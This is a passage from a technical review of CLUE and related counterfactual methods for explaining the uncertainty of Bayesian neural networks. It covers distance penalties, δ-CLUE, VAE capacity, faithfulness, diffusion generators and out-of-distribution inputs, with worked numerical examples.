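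The effect of the cross-entropy depends on whether that target is the full set of original probabilities or only the top class. Suppose the original prediction is 0.6 and 0.4, and the counterfactual prediction is 0.95 and 0.05. With the full probabilities as the target, the cross-entropy rises from 0.67 to 1.23, so the penalty discourages higher confidence. With the top class as the target, it falls from 0.51 to 0.05, so the penalty discourages only a change of class.

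In their main experiments, Antorán and colleagues set λ_y to 0, so CLUE had no penalty for changing the prediction. When they raised λ_y, fewer counterfactuals had a different predicted class from the original, but CLUE generally removed less uncertainty when the penalty was strong. On LSAT, Wine and COMPAS, CLUE removed slightly more uncertainty with small positive values than with zero.

On MNIST, with λ_y at about 0.7, the BNN's predictions for the counterfactuals matched the true labels of the original digits more often than its predictions for the originals did. This suggests that searching for a version of a digit that the BNN classifies confidently can sometimes correct a mistake. But the effect didn't appear on any other dataset, and Antorán and colleagues found it by comparing several values of λ_y on the same test digits, which tends to exaggerate how well the best value works.

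### A one-dimensional example

A made-up example with a single feature shows how much can depend on the weight. Let the decoder be the identity, so that the code z is also the input, and let the classifier give the first of two classes the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The original input is z₀ = 0.5, where p is 0.62 and the entropy is 0.663 nats. The slope of the entropy is −z p(1 − p), or −0.118 at the start. The search follows the slope of the loss in small steps, where the loss is

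L(z) = H(z) + λ |z − z₀|

| λ | Where the search ends | Entropy there | Total cost there | Point with the lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | z ≈ 3.5 | 0.13 | 0.43 | the same point |
| 0.15 | z = 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.663 | z ≈ 2.8, with a cost of 0.565 |
| 0.25 | z = 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.663 | the same point |

With λ = 0.10, moving right at first lowers the entropy by 0.118 per unit and adds only 0.10 to the distance penalty, so the search goes that way. It stops near 3.5, where the entropy curve has flattened and moving further would increase the penalty more than it reduced the entropy.

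With λ = 0.15, the first step increases the distance penalty by more than it reduces the entropy, so the search stays at the original input. But the entropy curve becomes steeper further on, reaching a slope of −0.224 near z = 1.5, and a search that got that far would end at a point where the total of entropy and penalty is lower. This total rises by only 0.003 nats, up to z ≈ 0.67, before it starts to fall. With λ = 0.25, the penalty per unit of distance exceeds the steepest slope anywhere on the curve, so the original input is the best answer.

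The search returns the original input for both of the larger weights, but for different reasons. Restarting the search from other points can distinguish the two cases. Antorán and colleagues add random noise of size 0.15 to the starting code. If that figure is a standard deviation, about 13% of restarts in this example would begin beyond the obstacle, and the chance of at least one doing so in ten restarts would be 75%. An optimiser with momentum, such as Adam, which CLUE uses, might also get past an obstacle this low, but a real latent space can have higher ones.

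Restarts don't guarantee an answer that meets the rejection threshold. With λ = 0.15, the best point has an entropy of about 0.22, which would exceed the COMPAS threshold of 0.2, and the only way to get below that threshold is to lower λ.

With the MNIST threshold of 0.5, the opposite problem occurs. The nearest sufficiently certain input is at z ≈ 1.4, but no value of λ makes the search stop there, because the entropy curve is still getting steeper at that point. As λ drops below 0.118, the search's endpoint jumps from 0.5 to about 3.2. The resulting counterfactual changes the input three times as much as necessary, and a user might think the whole change is part of the explanation.

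One remedy is to minimise the distance subject to a required level of certainty. Sokol and colleagues use another in a method that changes the input directly to find a counterfactual of a chosen class. They apply the distance penalty only once the model gives that class a probability of at least 0.5, so the penalty cannot keep the search stuck at its starting point.

Sokol and colleagues compared this method with a version that has no explicit distance penalty, on nine tabular datasets. The penalty made the counterfactuals more plausible and more similar to the originals, and similar inputs received more similar counterfactuals. However, the method reached the chosen class somewhat less reliably. Staying close therefore has benefits beyond a smaller change, at least when no generative model keeps the input realistic. In the same comparison, CLUE found no counterfactual at all on some datasets,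 even after a search over 50 settings of its hyperparameters. CLUE's distance penalty may have held the search at its starting point, but Sokol and colleagues didn't test this.

### A hard limit on the distance

A user can also set the largest acceptable change directly. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, confine the search to a ball of radius δ around the original input's latent code z₀:

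z_δ-CLUE = argmin L(z), subject to ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ δ

The constraint uses the Euclidean distance between codes. The ball already keeps the counterfactual near the original, so the penalty is optional and L can be H alone.

In the one-dimensional example, searching within a radius of 0.9 with no penalty gives z = 1.4, the answer that no value of λ could produce. The entropy there is just under 0.5.

The method runs many searches for each input, from different starting codes. Each follows the gradient as CLUE does, but after every step it checks whether the code has left the ball. If so, it moves the code back to the nearest point on the surface:

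z ← z₀ + δ (z − z₀)/‖z − z₀‖

The printed algorithm leaves out the z₀ at the front, both in the original paper and in Ley and colleagues' follow-up. Taken literally, it would move the code to a sphere around the origin of the latent space instead of around the original input. In 20 dimensions, a code drawn from the prior is typically about 4.5 from the origin, so with δ = 0.5 the printed formula would usually put the search about 4 or more away from the input it should stay close to. The published results show codes about δ away from z₀, so the program that produced them presumably used the correct formula.

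Unlike original CLUE, the algorithm keeps the result of a search only if the uncertainty is below the rejection threshold.

Ley and colleagues justify projecting at every step by comparing it with an unconstrained search that discards results outside the ball. For small δ, the ball contains few minima of H, so an unconstrained search would usually leave it and produce nothing usable. With projection, nearly all the results for small δ lie on the ball's surface, so δ largely determines how much the input changes. A small change in these counterfactuals is therefore not evidence that a small change is enough to reach the most confident nearby input. At larger radii, more searches settle at minima inside the ball.

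### What δ-CLUE found on MNIST

Ley and colleagues tested δ-CLUE on the eight most uncertain digits in the MNIST test set, with radii from 0.5 to 3.5. For each digit and radius, they ran 100 searches. They compared a loss of H alone with one that included the L1 penalty at λₓ ≈ 0.03, and they tried two ways of choosing starting codes:

- The random scheme picks a random direction from z₀ and a random distance up to δ.
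- The nearest-neighbour scheme finds the closest confident training example of each class and spaces the starting codes along the lines from z₀ towards these examples.

Both schemes search more of the latent space than CLUE's restarts do. If CLUE's noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 in each of 20 dimensions, it typically moves the starting code by only about 0.7. The follow-up paper criticises those restarts because they can keep finding minima in one limited region, or move far from it with no control over the distance.

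As the radius grew, the counterfactuals became more certain but moved further from the original images. Adding the L1 penalty greatly reduced the distance. It also raised the uncertainty, but Ley and colleagues considered the higher level acceptable, and the follow-up describes the increase as small. The penalty is therefore still useful alongside the hard limit, because inside a large ball it steers the search towards a nearer counterfactual when a distant one would be only slightly more certain.

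These results are for the best of the 100 counterfactuals. The averages followed the same trends but with higher uncertainty and distance, and the worst counterfactuals were far away and still uncertain. A user who runs a single search therefore can't expect the published performance.

The number of different digits among the counterfactuals also grew with the radius. A small ball typically contained only one class, so every search led to the same digit. Larger balls contained several classes, as well as different ways of writing the same digit, which Ley and colleagues counted by hand. The random scheme found the most classes, and its counterfactuals had lower uncertainty and stayed closer to the original than those from the nearest-neighbour scheme.

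In one case, a digit needed smaller changes to become a confident 2 than to become an equally confident 9 or 4. Ley and colleagues propose using such differences to calculate new class probabilities. They take the lowest combined score for uncertainty and distance found for each class, and weight the class in proportion to one over the square of that score. If the best 7 has a score of 0.5 and the best 9 has a score of 1.0, the weights are 4 and 1, so the 7 gets 80% and the 9 gets 20%. They demonstrated this on one misclassified digit, which is too little evidence to tell whether the new probabilities are more accurate than the BNN's own.

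Covering all the possibilities takes many searches. Ley and colleagues report that the mix of classes stabilises with more searches, which they take as a sign that the method finds all the minima in the ball. For one digit, however, good examples of class 2 appeared late and no 1, 3 or 6 appeared in 100 searches, so they suspected that more searches were needed. The ball may instead contain no confident 1, 3 or 6. Many of the results are near-duplicates, so the follow-up optimises for diversity directly.

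The follow-up also tested whether the gradient steps are necessary by picking random codes in the ball and keeping the best. This was faster but gave far worse counterfactuals than starting a gradient search from the same codes.

The experiments use only eight digits, all from the extreme end of a test set of 10,000, so they show how the method behaves on very ambiguous images but not which radius would suit a typical rejected digit.

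### Choosing the radius

A radius in latent units is hard to interpret. Two codes drawn independently from a 20-dimensional prior are typically about 6.3 apart, so a radius of 3.5 is more than half the distance between two unrelated digits, and the counterfactuals at that radius are only loosely local.

The right radius δ also depends on the VAE. The follow-up repeated the experiment with different numbers of latent dimensions and found that more dimensions required a larger δ. In its work on diversity, it used a radius of 4 on MNIST but 1 on Credit. Ley and colleagues suggest basing δ on the latent distance to the nearest training examples of each class, or showing the user counterfactuals for several radii.

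A λ or δ tuned for one model may be wrong for another that is equally accurate. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) ran the same local search on several image or data encoders with linear classifiers on top. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in whether the search could change their prediction and in how far it had to move. Replacing only the classifier also changed the results. These counterfactuals were meant to change predictions, not reduce uncertainty, but the location of nearby confident inputs also depends on where a model puts its decision boundaries.

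Even for a single model, a latent step of length 1 may redraw a digit in one direction and barely alter it in another. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* proposes measuring a latent step by its effect on the classifier's last internal layer. With J for the decoder's Jacobian and K for the Jacobian of that layer with respect to the input, a small step Δz has a squared length of approximately

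‖K J Δz‖²

This addresses a concern of Sokol and colleagues, who note that counterfactuals can be unrealistic when the distance conflicts with how the model represents similarity. The drawback for explaining uncertainty is that a visible change the classifier ignores would add almost nothing to the distance, so a counterfactual could look quite different from the original and still count as close.

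### When a small shift counts as a large change

Pixel distances have the opposite fault, because they can be large between images that look almost the same to a person. Erasing a white vertical stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall from a black background changes 60 pixels. Moving the stroke five pixels to the right changes 120, because 60 turn black and another 60 turn white. The L1 distance is therefore twice as large for the shift as for the erasure. At CLUE's MNIST weight, the distance penalty for the shift would be 3.8 nats, more than the highest possible entropy for ten classes.

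Ley and colleagues shifted an MNIST digit horizontally, vertically and diagonally, and measured how far each shifted image was from the original, relative to the distance between the original and an empty image. Neither L1 nor Euclidean distance worked well, even for shifts of five pixels. Measuring the distance between latent codes didn't solve the problem, so replacing the pixel penalty with a limit on latent distance (a δ-ball) wouldn't either.

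Earlier work found two alternative distances effective on MNIST. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together, and the other compares images at several small offsets. For more complex images, the follow-up suggests the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two collections of images. It can therefore score a set of counterfactuals, but it does not directly give the distance between one input and its counterfactual.

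The fault matters little for MNIST, where the digits are centred and ambiguity usually comes from the shape of a stroke. It matters more for photographs, where a model may be unsure because an object is partly outside the frame. The natural explanation would move the object into view, but that change would incur one of the largest pixel penalties.

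## How much of the explanation comes from the generative model?

The change that CLUE shows a user is the difference between the counterfactual and the original input. Some of that difference exists before the search takes a single step, because a VAE rarely reproduces an input exactly. If z₀ is the encoder's code for the original x₀ and g is the decoder, the change has two parts:

x_CLUE − x₀ = [g(z₀) − x₀] + [g(z_CLUE) − g(z₀)]

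The reconstruction gap, g(z₀) − x₀, comes from encoding and decoding the input, so it would be the same whichever predictor one wanted to explain. Only the search change, g(z_CLUE) − g(z₀), depends on the predictor's uncertainty. But some of that change also reduces the reconstruction error, because the distance penalty pulls the decoded input towards x₀. Running the search again without the uncertainty term would show how much of the change comes from reducing this error.

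The drop in uncertainty splits in the same way. Suppose a digit has an entropy of 1.2 nats, its reconstruction 0.7 and its CLUE 0.2. The total drop is 1.0 nats, half from the reconstruction and half from the search. When Antorán and colleagues compare VAEs of different sizes, they measure the drop from the reconstruction, which would give 0.5 here. When they compare CLUE with other methods on real data, they measure it from the original input, which would give 1.0.

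For images, the map makes the mixing worse because it squares the total change in each pixel. If the VAE brightens a pixel by 0.3 and the search brightens it by another 0.3, the map shows 0.36, four times the 0.09 that the search would produce alone. The percentile filter for tabular data hides small reconstruction errors but not large ones.

Comparing the CLUE with the reconstruction instead of the original would remove the difference between the original and its reconstruction from the display, but that difference sometimes includes the feature that caused the uncertainty. If an odd stroke made the model unsure and the VAE leaves it out, the entropy falls before the search starts, and a map showing only what the search changed would not show the stroke.

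*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) uses reconstructions as explanations for this or a similar reason. The paper compares five ways of producing images on which a classifier has high "competency", a generalised measure of its confidence. Three follow a gradient (in the image, in a feature space or in an autoencoder's latent space), one looks up nearest neighbours in the latent space, and one passes the image through the autoencoder. On two datasets with six known causes of low competency, reconstruction was among the three most promising methods, along with the two latent-space methods. However, a reconstruction cannot show which of the omitted details mattered to the classifier. Displaying the original, the reconstruction and the CLUE side by side, each with its entropy, would at least let a user see both parts of the change.

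### What a small VAE cannot draw

Antorán and colleagues generated CLUEs with VAEs of different capacities on all five of their datasets. On MNIST, small VAEs removed much of the entropy of uncertain digits merely by reconstructing them. Ambiguous digits tend to be atypical, and a small VAE turns them into more typical shapes, which the BNN classifies more confidently. The resulting CLUEs highlighted whatever the VAE could not draw. The BNN was more certain about these CLUEs than about the original digits, but unnecessary changes made them very different from the originals.

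Larger VAEs preserved more of the original uncertainty in their reconstructions, and the L1 distance between originals and CLUEs shrank. The entropy of the final CLUEs was about the same for small and large VAEs, so the total drop in entropy was too. The total drop alone therefore does not show whether the VAE removed the source of the uncertainty during reconstruction or left it for the search to find.

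Some of the smallest VAEs produced CLUEs that Antorán and colleagues call degenerate. These CLUEs either left the input unchanged or changed it a lot for little reduction in uncertainty. Datasets with more features needed larger latent spaces. The final models had 4 latent dimensions for LSAT and COMPAS, 6 for Wine, 8 for Credit and 20 for MNIST. The VAE can also learn from unlabelled inputs, so a shortage of labelled data need not limit it.

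Ley and colleagues later varied the number of latent dimensions in δ-CLUE, minimising uncertainty without the L1 penalty. With fewer dimensions, the CLUEs were blurrier and less uncertain, because the decoder produced generic, smoothed shapes. Searches within a given radius also found a greater variety of digits, which they again attribute to failed reconstruction. Poor reconstruction can therefore improve a VAE's scores for both certainty and diversity.

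In these tests, the uncertainty of the CLUEs rose with the number of latent dimensions, whereas Antorán and colleagues found that it stayed steady. The fixed radius may explain the difference, since a ball with the same radius covers less of a latent space with more dimensions.

Antorán and colleagues report only benefits from extra capacity, but those benefits must have a limit. A VAE with 784 latent dimensions that could reproduce every possible image would no longer filter out adversarial noise, so the search would be no safer than gradient descent on the pixels. Ideally, the VAE has enough capacity to generate unusual strokes but not enough to generate random noise.

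### Codes that decode to poor digits

Large latent spaces also tend to have regions where the decoder produces unrealistic inputs. Training pushes the codes of real data towards the prior p(z), but it doesn't guarantee a match. Their actual distribution is the aggregate posterior:

q(z) = ∫ q(z | x) p(x) dx

Suppose that the latent space has one dimension, and half of the data have codes around −0.95 and half around 0.95, each half with a standard deviation of 0.3. Together the codes have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1, like the prior. But only about 2% of the encoded data lie between −0.35 and 0.35, compared with 27% of codes drawn from the prior, so training has hardly constrained what the decoder produces there.

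In the two-dimensional MNIST example, gaps between clusters in the latent space produced poor digits with high uncertainty. The outskirts of the space, where the prior itself has little probability, also produced digits with high uncertainty.

CLUE's objective has no term that keeps the code out of such regions. The BNN's uncertainty gives some protection because it forms a ridge around each cluster, so a search moving downhill tends to end inside a cluster. But this protection relies on the same uncertainty estimates that CLUE is supposed to explain. If the BNN assigns low uncertainty to a malformed digit, the search will move towards it, and the distance penalty won't prevent this if the digit resembles the original.

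The protection is weaker when CLUE targets aleatoric uncertainty alone. A shape unlike any training digit should raise epistemic uncertainty but may leave aleatoric uncertainty low. Ordinary neural networks don't estimate epistemic uncertainty at all. Antorán and colleagues applied CLUE to such networks on all five datasets and found that it still lowered their uncertainty effectively, with larger changes for more uncertain inputs. But they measured only the networks' own uncertainty and the L1 distance, and neither would reveal an unrealistic counterfactual.

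A two-stage VAE, a design that Antorán and colleagues take from Dai and Wipf (2019), reduces the mismatch. After training an ordinary VAE, one encodes the data and trains a second VAE on the codes. The second VAE has its own latent code u, and the full model is

p(x, z, u) = p(x | z) p(z | u) p(u)

To generate an input, one draws u from its prior, decodes u into z, and decodes z into x. The second VAE has learned which values of z occur, so it seldom produces others. In the one-dimensional example, an ideal second VAE would give the region of z between −0.35 and 0.35 only 2% probability, as in the data. This gap is 0.7 wide in z but would be only about 0.06 wide in u.

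On MNIST, Antorán and colleagues found that many digits decoded from random values of z were malformed, while those decoded from random values of u were clean. They used the two-stage design only for the model that generates artificial data for their tests. CLUE itself searches the latent space of a single-stage VAE. If it searched over u instead, less of the space would decode to malformed inputs. The search might also be less stable, because the decoded input would change very quickly inside the narrow strips of bad codes that remain.

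### Plausible explanations of an unreliable predictor

A better generative model makes counterfactuals more realistic, but it can also hide a predictor's faults. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) argues that a separate generative model learns what realistic inputs look like in place of the predictor. The explanation may then look plausible even if the predictor hasn't learned this.

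They illustrate this with a simple MNIST classifier that is over 90% accurate but was not trained to resist adversarial examples. They used three methods to alter an image of a 9 so that the classifier would predict 7. Wachter and colleagues' direct search gave an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, and a method that relies on the classifier's own confidence gave what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, the latent search for class changes, gave a believable 7. The classifier labelled all three images as 7 with high confidence. A user who saw only the believable 7 would not learn that an almost invisible change to the 9 also produces this prediction.

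The objection applies equally to CLUE. Suppose two BNNs are unsure about the same digit. One becomes confident only if a stroke becomes clearer, while the other also becomes confident if a few stray pixels change. With the same VAE, both could receive the same CLUE, which would hide the second network's weakness.

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual for a target class y⁺ plausible if it could come from p(x | y⁺), the true distribution of inputs in that class. They call it faithful if it could come from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has implicitly learned. To estimate this learned distribution, they define an input's energy as minus the logit of the target class (the raw score that the classifier turns into a probability). They then start from random inputs and repeatedly take small, noisy steps towards lower energy. If the target class is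 the digit 7, this produces samples of what the classifier treats as a typical 7.

The unfaithfulness score is the average distance from a counterfactual to these samples. The implausibility score is its average distance to real training examples of the target class.

They also propose a method, ECCCo, that finds a counterfactual x′ by minimising

L_clf(x′, y⁺) + λ₁ d(x′, x) + λ₂ E_θ(x′ | y⁺) + λ₃ Ω(x′)

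L_clf is the classification loss for the target class, d is the distance from the original x, and E_θ is the energy. The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to give each input a set of labels that remain credible at a chosen error rate. The penalty grows with the number of labels in the set. This works for any classifier whose gradients are available, so ECCCo needs neither a BNN nor a generative model. A variant, ECCCo+, restricts the search to the data's main directions of variation, found by principal component analysis, and uses as many dimensions as the VAE in REVISE.

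Altmeyer and colleagues tested the methods on eight datasets. The results for California Housing, a tabular dataset, show the objection most clearly. One predictor is an ensemble of ordinary networks, and the other is an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. Lower scores are better:

| Predictor | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
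|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Direct search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Direct search | 1.71 | 0.99 |

REVISE's counterfactuals have about the same implausibility for both predictors (0.58 and 0.59), although the ordinary networks model the data much less realistically. A user could not detect this difference by looking at the counterfactuals. ECCCo's implausibility, by contrast, falls from 1.94 to 0.69 when the predictor has learned the data better. For the joint energy models, REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo, so the VAE does harm mainly when the predictor has learned the data poorly.

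The advantage in faithfulness is small even then. ECCCo's score for the ordinary networks is only 7% lower than REVISE's. On MNIST, Altmeyer and colleagues measured the structural difference between images. ECCCo scored 0.243 and REVISE 0.248 for a simple network, and both scored 0.248 for a convolutional one. The measure also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo directly minimises the energy that defines the samples.

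A deeper problem is that an ordinary classifier's predictions don't determine its energy. Adding the same number to all the logits for an input changes the energy but leaves every class probability, and therefore H, the same. Two networks with identical predictions and uncertainty can thus have different "learned distributions" and receive different faithfulness scores. The training objective of joint energy models constrains the added number, but the usual classification loss does not.

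ECCCo+ searches in a smaller space than ECCCo, but its explanations were usually about as faithful or more so, so the smaller space did not in itself reduce faithfulness. The exceptions tended to involve fragile predictors, such as the simple MNIST network, which Altmeyer and colleagues suspect of reacting to variation that the principal components leave out. Small VAEs cause the same kind of problem for CLUE.

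An explanation that faithfully showed how fragile the predictor is wouldn't help many users. Antorán and colleagues give the example of telling a rejected loan applicant that an age of −10 would have secured the loan. Also, if suitable adversarial noise can make the BNN confident about almost any ambiguous digit, the noise doesn't show what is ambiguous about a particular one. CLUE evaluates the real predictor on every decoded input, so the realistic changes it finds do lower the uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether unrealistic changes would too.

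A doctor who wants to know which part of a scan to look at again can usually ignore that possibility, but a developer deciding whether to trust the uncertainty estimates cannot. The developer should also run the direct gradient search, which takes little compute and exposes the weakness that the VAE hides.

### What newer generators change

The VAEs in the original experiments handled only tables and small greyscale images. For Synbols, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images of symbols, Ley and colleagues switched to a hierarchical VAE, and they left photographs of faces to future work. Research on image counterfactuals has since moved largely to diffusion models, which produce sharper images than VAEs. Diffusion models learn to turn noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps.

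The diffusion autoencoder is the closest replacement for CLUE's VAE. It encodes an image into a compact semantic code, which captures features such as a facial expression, and a stochastic code, which captures the fine detail that the semantic code leaves out. The decoder uses both to reconstruct the image accurately. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, search only the semantic code. For a regressor r and a target value ỹ, such as a particular age, they minimise

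(r(g(z)) − ỹ)² + λ ‖z − z₀‖₁

with λ = 0.00001, and stop when the prediction is within 0.05 of the target. Here z is the semantic code, and the decoder g also receives the original image's stochastic code.

If the predictor's standard deviation replaced the squared error, this would be almost the same as CLUE, except that distance would be measured between codes instead of inputs. It would also ease the conflict over capacity, because the stochastic code can shrink the reconstruction gap without adding dimensions to the search. But the search could not remove uncertainty caused by a detail that only the stochastic code records.

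Ha and Bender compared this latent-space method with one that changes the pixels and uses a diffusion model as a filter. The filter adds some noise to the changed image and then removes it, which strips out adversarial patterns. On photographs of faces and a synthetic dataset, the pixel method changed less of the image, while the latent method gave better images and allowed larger changes in meaning. The pixel method had to run without a distance penalty, which stopped the search from changing the predicted value enough.

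A diffusion decoder would increase the running time steeply. If the decoder takes 50 denoising steps, CLUE's maximum of 35 iterations would require 1,750 passes through the diffusion network, plus backpropagation.

Many other methods avoid repeated decoding by using a classifier to steer the denoising as it happens. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that this usually requires a classifier that works on noisy images. That requirement would be even harder to meet for an uncertainty explanation, because a good BNN should be unsure about a noisy image, so its uncertainty would reflect the noise more than the content.

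Oueslati and colleagues instead build a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling", into the diffusion model and let the user switch them on or off. In tests on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, adding a smile changed a separate classifier's output in 98% of cases. Adding a beard to a woman's face did so in only 1.3%, compared with 75% for a rival method. Bearded women are rare in CelebA, and the diffusion model suppressed the edit. Oueslati and colleagues present this as respect for the data manifold. But the rival method's result shows that the classifier does respond to such beards, which a user of the new method would not find out.

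A similar bias could affect one of CLUE's main uses, finding groups that are under-represented in the training data. A generative model trained on the same data also has few examples of those groups. During reconstruction, it may replace their unusual features with common ones and so remove the cause of the uncertainty before the search begins.

Some recent methods rely almost entirely on the generative model. *DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) sorts the semantic codes of a diffusion autoencoder into clusters, trains a linear classifier to tell the clusters apart, and moves an image's code along the direction for the desired cluster. Its images had a Fréchet inception distance of 9.26, compared with 11.0 for an earlier method (lower is better). However, the procedure uses no separately trained predictor, so its images show how classes vary in the data, not how any deployed model behaves.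 One of the methods in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* likewise edits the latent code, simply by reversing the sign of one component.

The opposite approach is to use the same model as both generator and predictor. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) classifies an image by reconstructing it under each possible diagnosis and choosing the diagnosis with the smallest error. The same model also provides uncertainty estimates and counterfactual images, so the explanation comes from the model that made the prediction. Discarding its uncertain predictions improved its accuracy, which suggests the estimates are informative. But its counterfactuals change the diagnosis, for example from melanoma to healthy lesion, and do not show what would reduce the model's uncertainty.

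None of these diffusion methods searches for lower uncertainty, and several would need redesign to do so because they must be given the desired outcome in advance. For example, *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) passes the target label through a text encoder to guide image generation. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) uses predictive uncertainty, but to find class changes that remain valid across many plausible versions of a predictor. The recent work on low competency explains a form of uncertainty, but it still relies on an autoencoder.

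## What happens when the input is out of distribution?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the model's training data, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. Antorán and colleagues state that CLUE returns the nearest in-distribution analogue of an OOD input. For the shoe, that would be a digit, which may not explain why the model was unsure about the shoe.

They offer one illustration as evidence, a handwritten digit whose lower part the search corrects. Their experiments don't test the claim, because the points they explained were roughly the 20% most uncertain in each dataset's ordinary test set. These points may be ambiguous or untidy, but they come from the same source as the training data. Ley and colleagues designed their later variants for uncertain inputs in general. There appears to be no published test of the claim on OOD inputs, so for now one has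 to judge it from how the method works.

### What the search can return

The encoder learns where to place ordinary inputs in the latent space, but its training doesn't determine a sensible code for kinds of input that were absent from the training data. The decoder then turns whatever code it receives into the kind of output it was trained to produce.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, analyse a simple case in which all the training points lie on the diagonal of a plane, so their two coordinates are equal. A linear autoencoder (an encoder and decoder without a VAE's prior) with one latent number moves every point to the closest place on the diagonal. The point (3, 1) comes back as (2, 2), which is the nearest analogue in Antorán and colleagues' sense. But (100, 100) comes back unchanged, even if no training point had a coordinate above 5. The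 decoder's possible outputs may extend far beyond the training data, so the result for an OOD input can itself be OOD.

Calling CLUE's output the "nearest" in-distribution analogue is also too strong. CLUE minimises distance plus uncertainty, so it may return a more distant analogue instead of a closer one with higher uncertainty. For example, a digit halfway between 7 and 9 can be in-distribution, but the search penalises it because the model's prediction for it is uncertain.

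If the decoder can't reproduce the input x₀, the distance has a floor:

d_min = min over z of ‖g(z) − x₀‖₁

However confident the model becomes, the total loss can't fall below λₓ d_min, where λₓ is the weight on distance and d_min is the distance from the input to the closest image the decoder can produce. At CLUE's MNIST weight, if that distance is equivalent to switching 100 pixels from black to white, the loss is at least 3.2 nats, which is more than the highest possible entropy.

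Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change which code is best, but it can change where CLUE stops, because the minimum improvement that counts as progress is proportional to the initial loss. If the constant raises the initial loss from 1.2 to 4.4, an iteration has to lower the loss by 0.044 instead of 0.012 to count as progress. A search that lowers it by 0.03 nats per iteration would then stop after three iterations. For strange inputs, CLUE may therefore stop close to the encoder's arbitrary starting code.

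Parts of the input that the decoder can't reproduce also influence the search. Under the L1 distance, reducing a pixel's error by a given amount lowers the distance equally whether the pixel is far from its target or nearly right. If a blot lies where a 9 would have its tail, the distance term is lower for latent codes that put ink there, whatever the rest of the image looks like.

### A stray mark, a letter and an impossible record

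If a clear 7 has a pen mark of 15 white pixels in one corner, the decoder draws the 7 without the mark because it wasn't trained on such marks. The floor is then only about 0.5 nats. If the BNN is confident about the clean 7, CLUE highlights the mark for removal. This explains the uncertainty if the mark caused it, which one can check by erasing only the mark and running the BNN again. If the entropy stays high, the cause is probably another detail that the VAE also changed. The nearest-analogue claim is most convincing for inputs like this, where most of the image resembles the training data.

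If the input is a capital A, the counterfactual might be an image that the classifier confidently labels a 4, because the decoder can draw only digits and digit-like shapes. CLUE would then show which strokes to add and remove, just as it would for an untidy 4. But the user needs to know that the image isn't a digit, and no counterfactual digit can show that. CLUE has replaced the input instead of explaining the uncertainty about it, and starting the search from a different latent code might have produced a 9.

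Letters such as O and Z look so much like 0 and 2 that the BNN may classify them confidently and the VAE may reproduce them well, in which case the mistake can't be detected from the pixels.

The third case is a record of an employee aged 22 with 30 years of service. Suppose that age and service rise together so closely in the training data that, after rescaling, the decoder always gives them the same value, z. The record has −1.5 for age and 1.5 for service, so its distance from the decoder's output is

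|z + 1.5| + |z − 1.5|

This equals 3 for every z from −1.5 to 1.5. A young employee with short service, an older one with long service and anyone in between are all equally near, so the choice between them depends on the model's uncertainty. If the model is most confident about older employees, CLUE will raise the age and leave the length of service unchanged, even if the length of service was the value that was mistyped.

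The result partly explains the uncertainty. It shows that age and service don't fit together, which may well be why the model is uncertain, but CLUE may change the correct entry instead of the wrong one. Several searches from different starting codes might reveal both possible repairs, but only if the VAE has learned the rule that the record breaks. A VAE can miss such rules, as the REVISE profile with a recent bill larger than the six-month maximum shows.

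### When the model is confident far from its data

All three cases apply only when the model is uncertain enough to trigger CLUE. If the model is confident about an OOD input, the system accepts the prediction and the user sees no explanation.

A recent introduction, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), calls model uncertainty the "premier method" for OOD detection. It says epistemic uncertainty should be near zero within the training set and high outside it. Antorán and colleagues' BNN did not behave this way on two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Its epistemic uncertainty grew only vertically, so an input far to the left or right could be mistaken for one similar to the training data. They attribute this to the assumptions built into a neural network's design and to the difficulty of characterising the distribution over its weights.

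*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows with a thought experiment that more accurate inference would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that a model considers only two hypotheses, which disagree about every possible input, and that the training data cover a limited range and fit only one of them. Correct Bayesian inference then rejects the other, and the model's epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including far outside that range. Epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement among the hypotheses that remain plausible given the data, and these need not disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

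D'Angelo and Henning then examined networks of infinite width. With suitable priors, these become Gaussian processes, for which Bayesian regression can be exact. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the outputs for two inputs are related. With the popular RBF kernel, this relation fades with distance. After one noise-free training point, the variance at a distance r is

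1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)

where ℓ is the kernel's length scale and the variance before training is 1. The variance is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ, which is how an OOD detector should behave.

With the kernels that correspond to common network designs, by contrast, uncertainty did not reflect where the training inputs lay, and results from ordinary finite networks were consistent with this. Some less common designs, such as networks with cosine activations, come closer to the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning also suspect a trade-off, because a prior that commits a network to a pattern beyond the training points helps it generalise but also makes it confident there.

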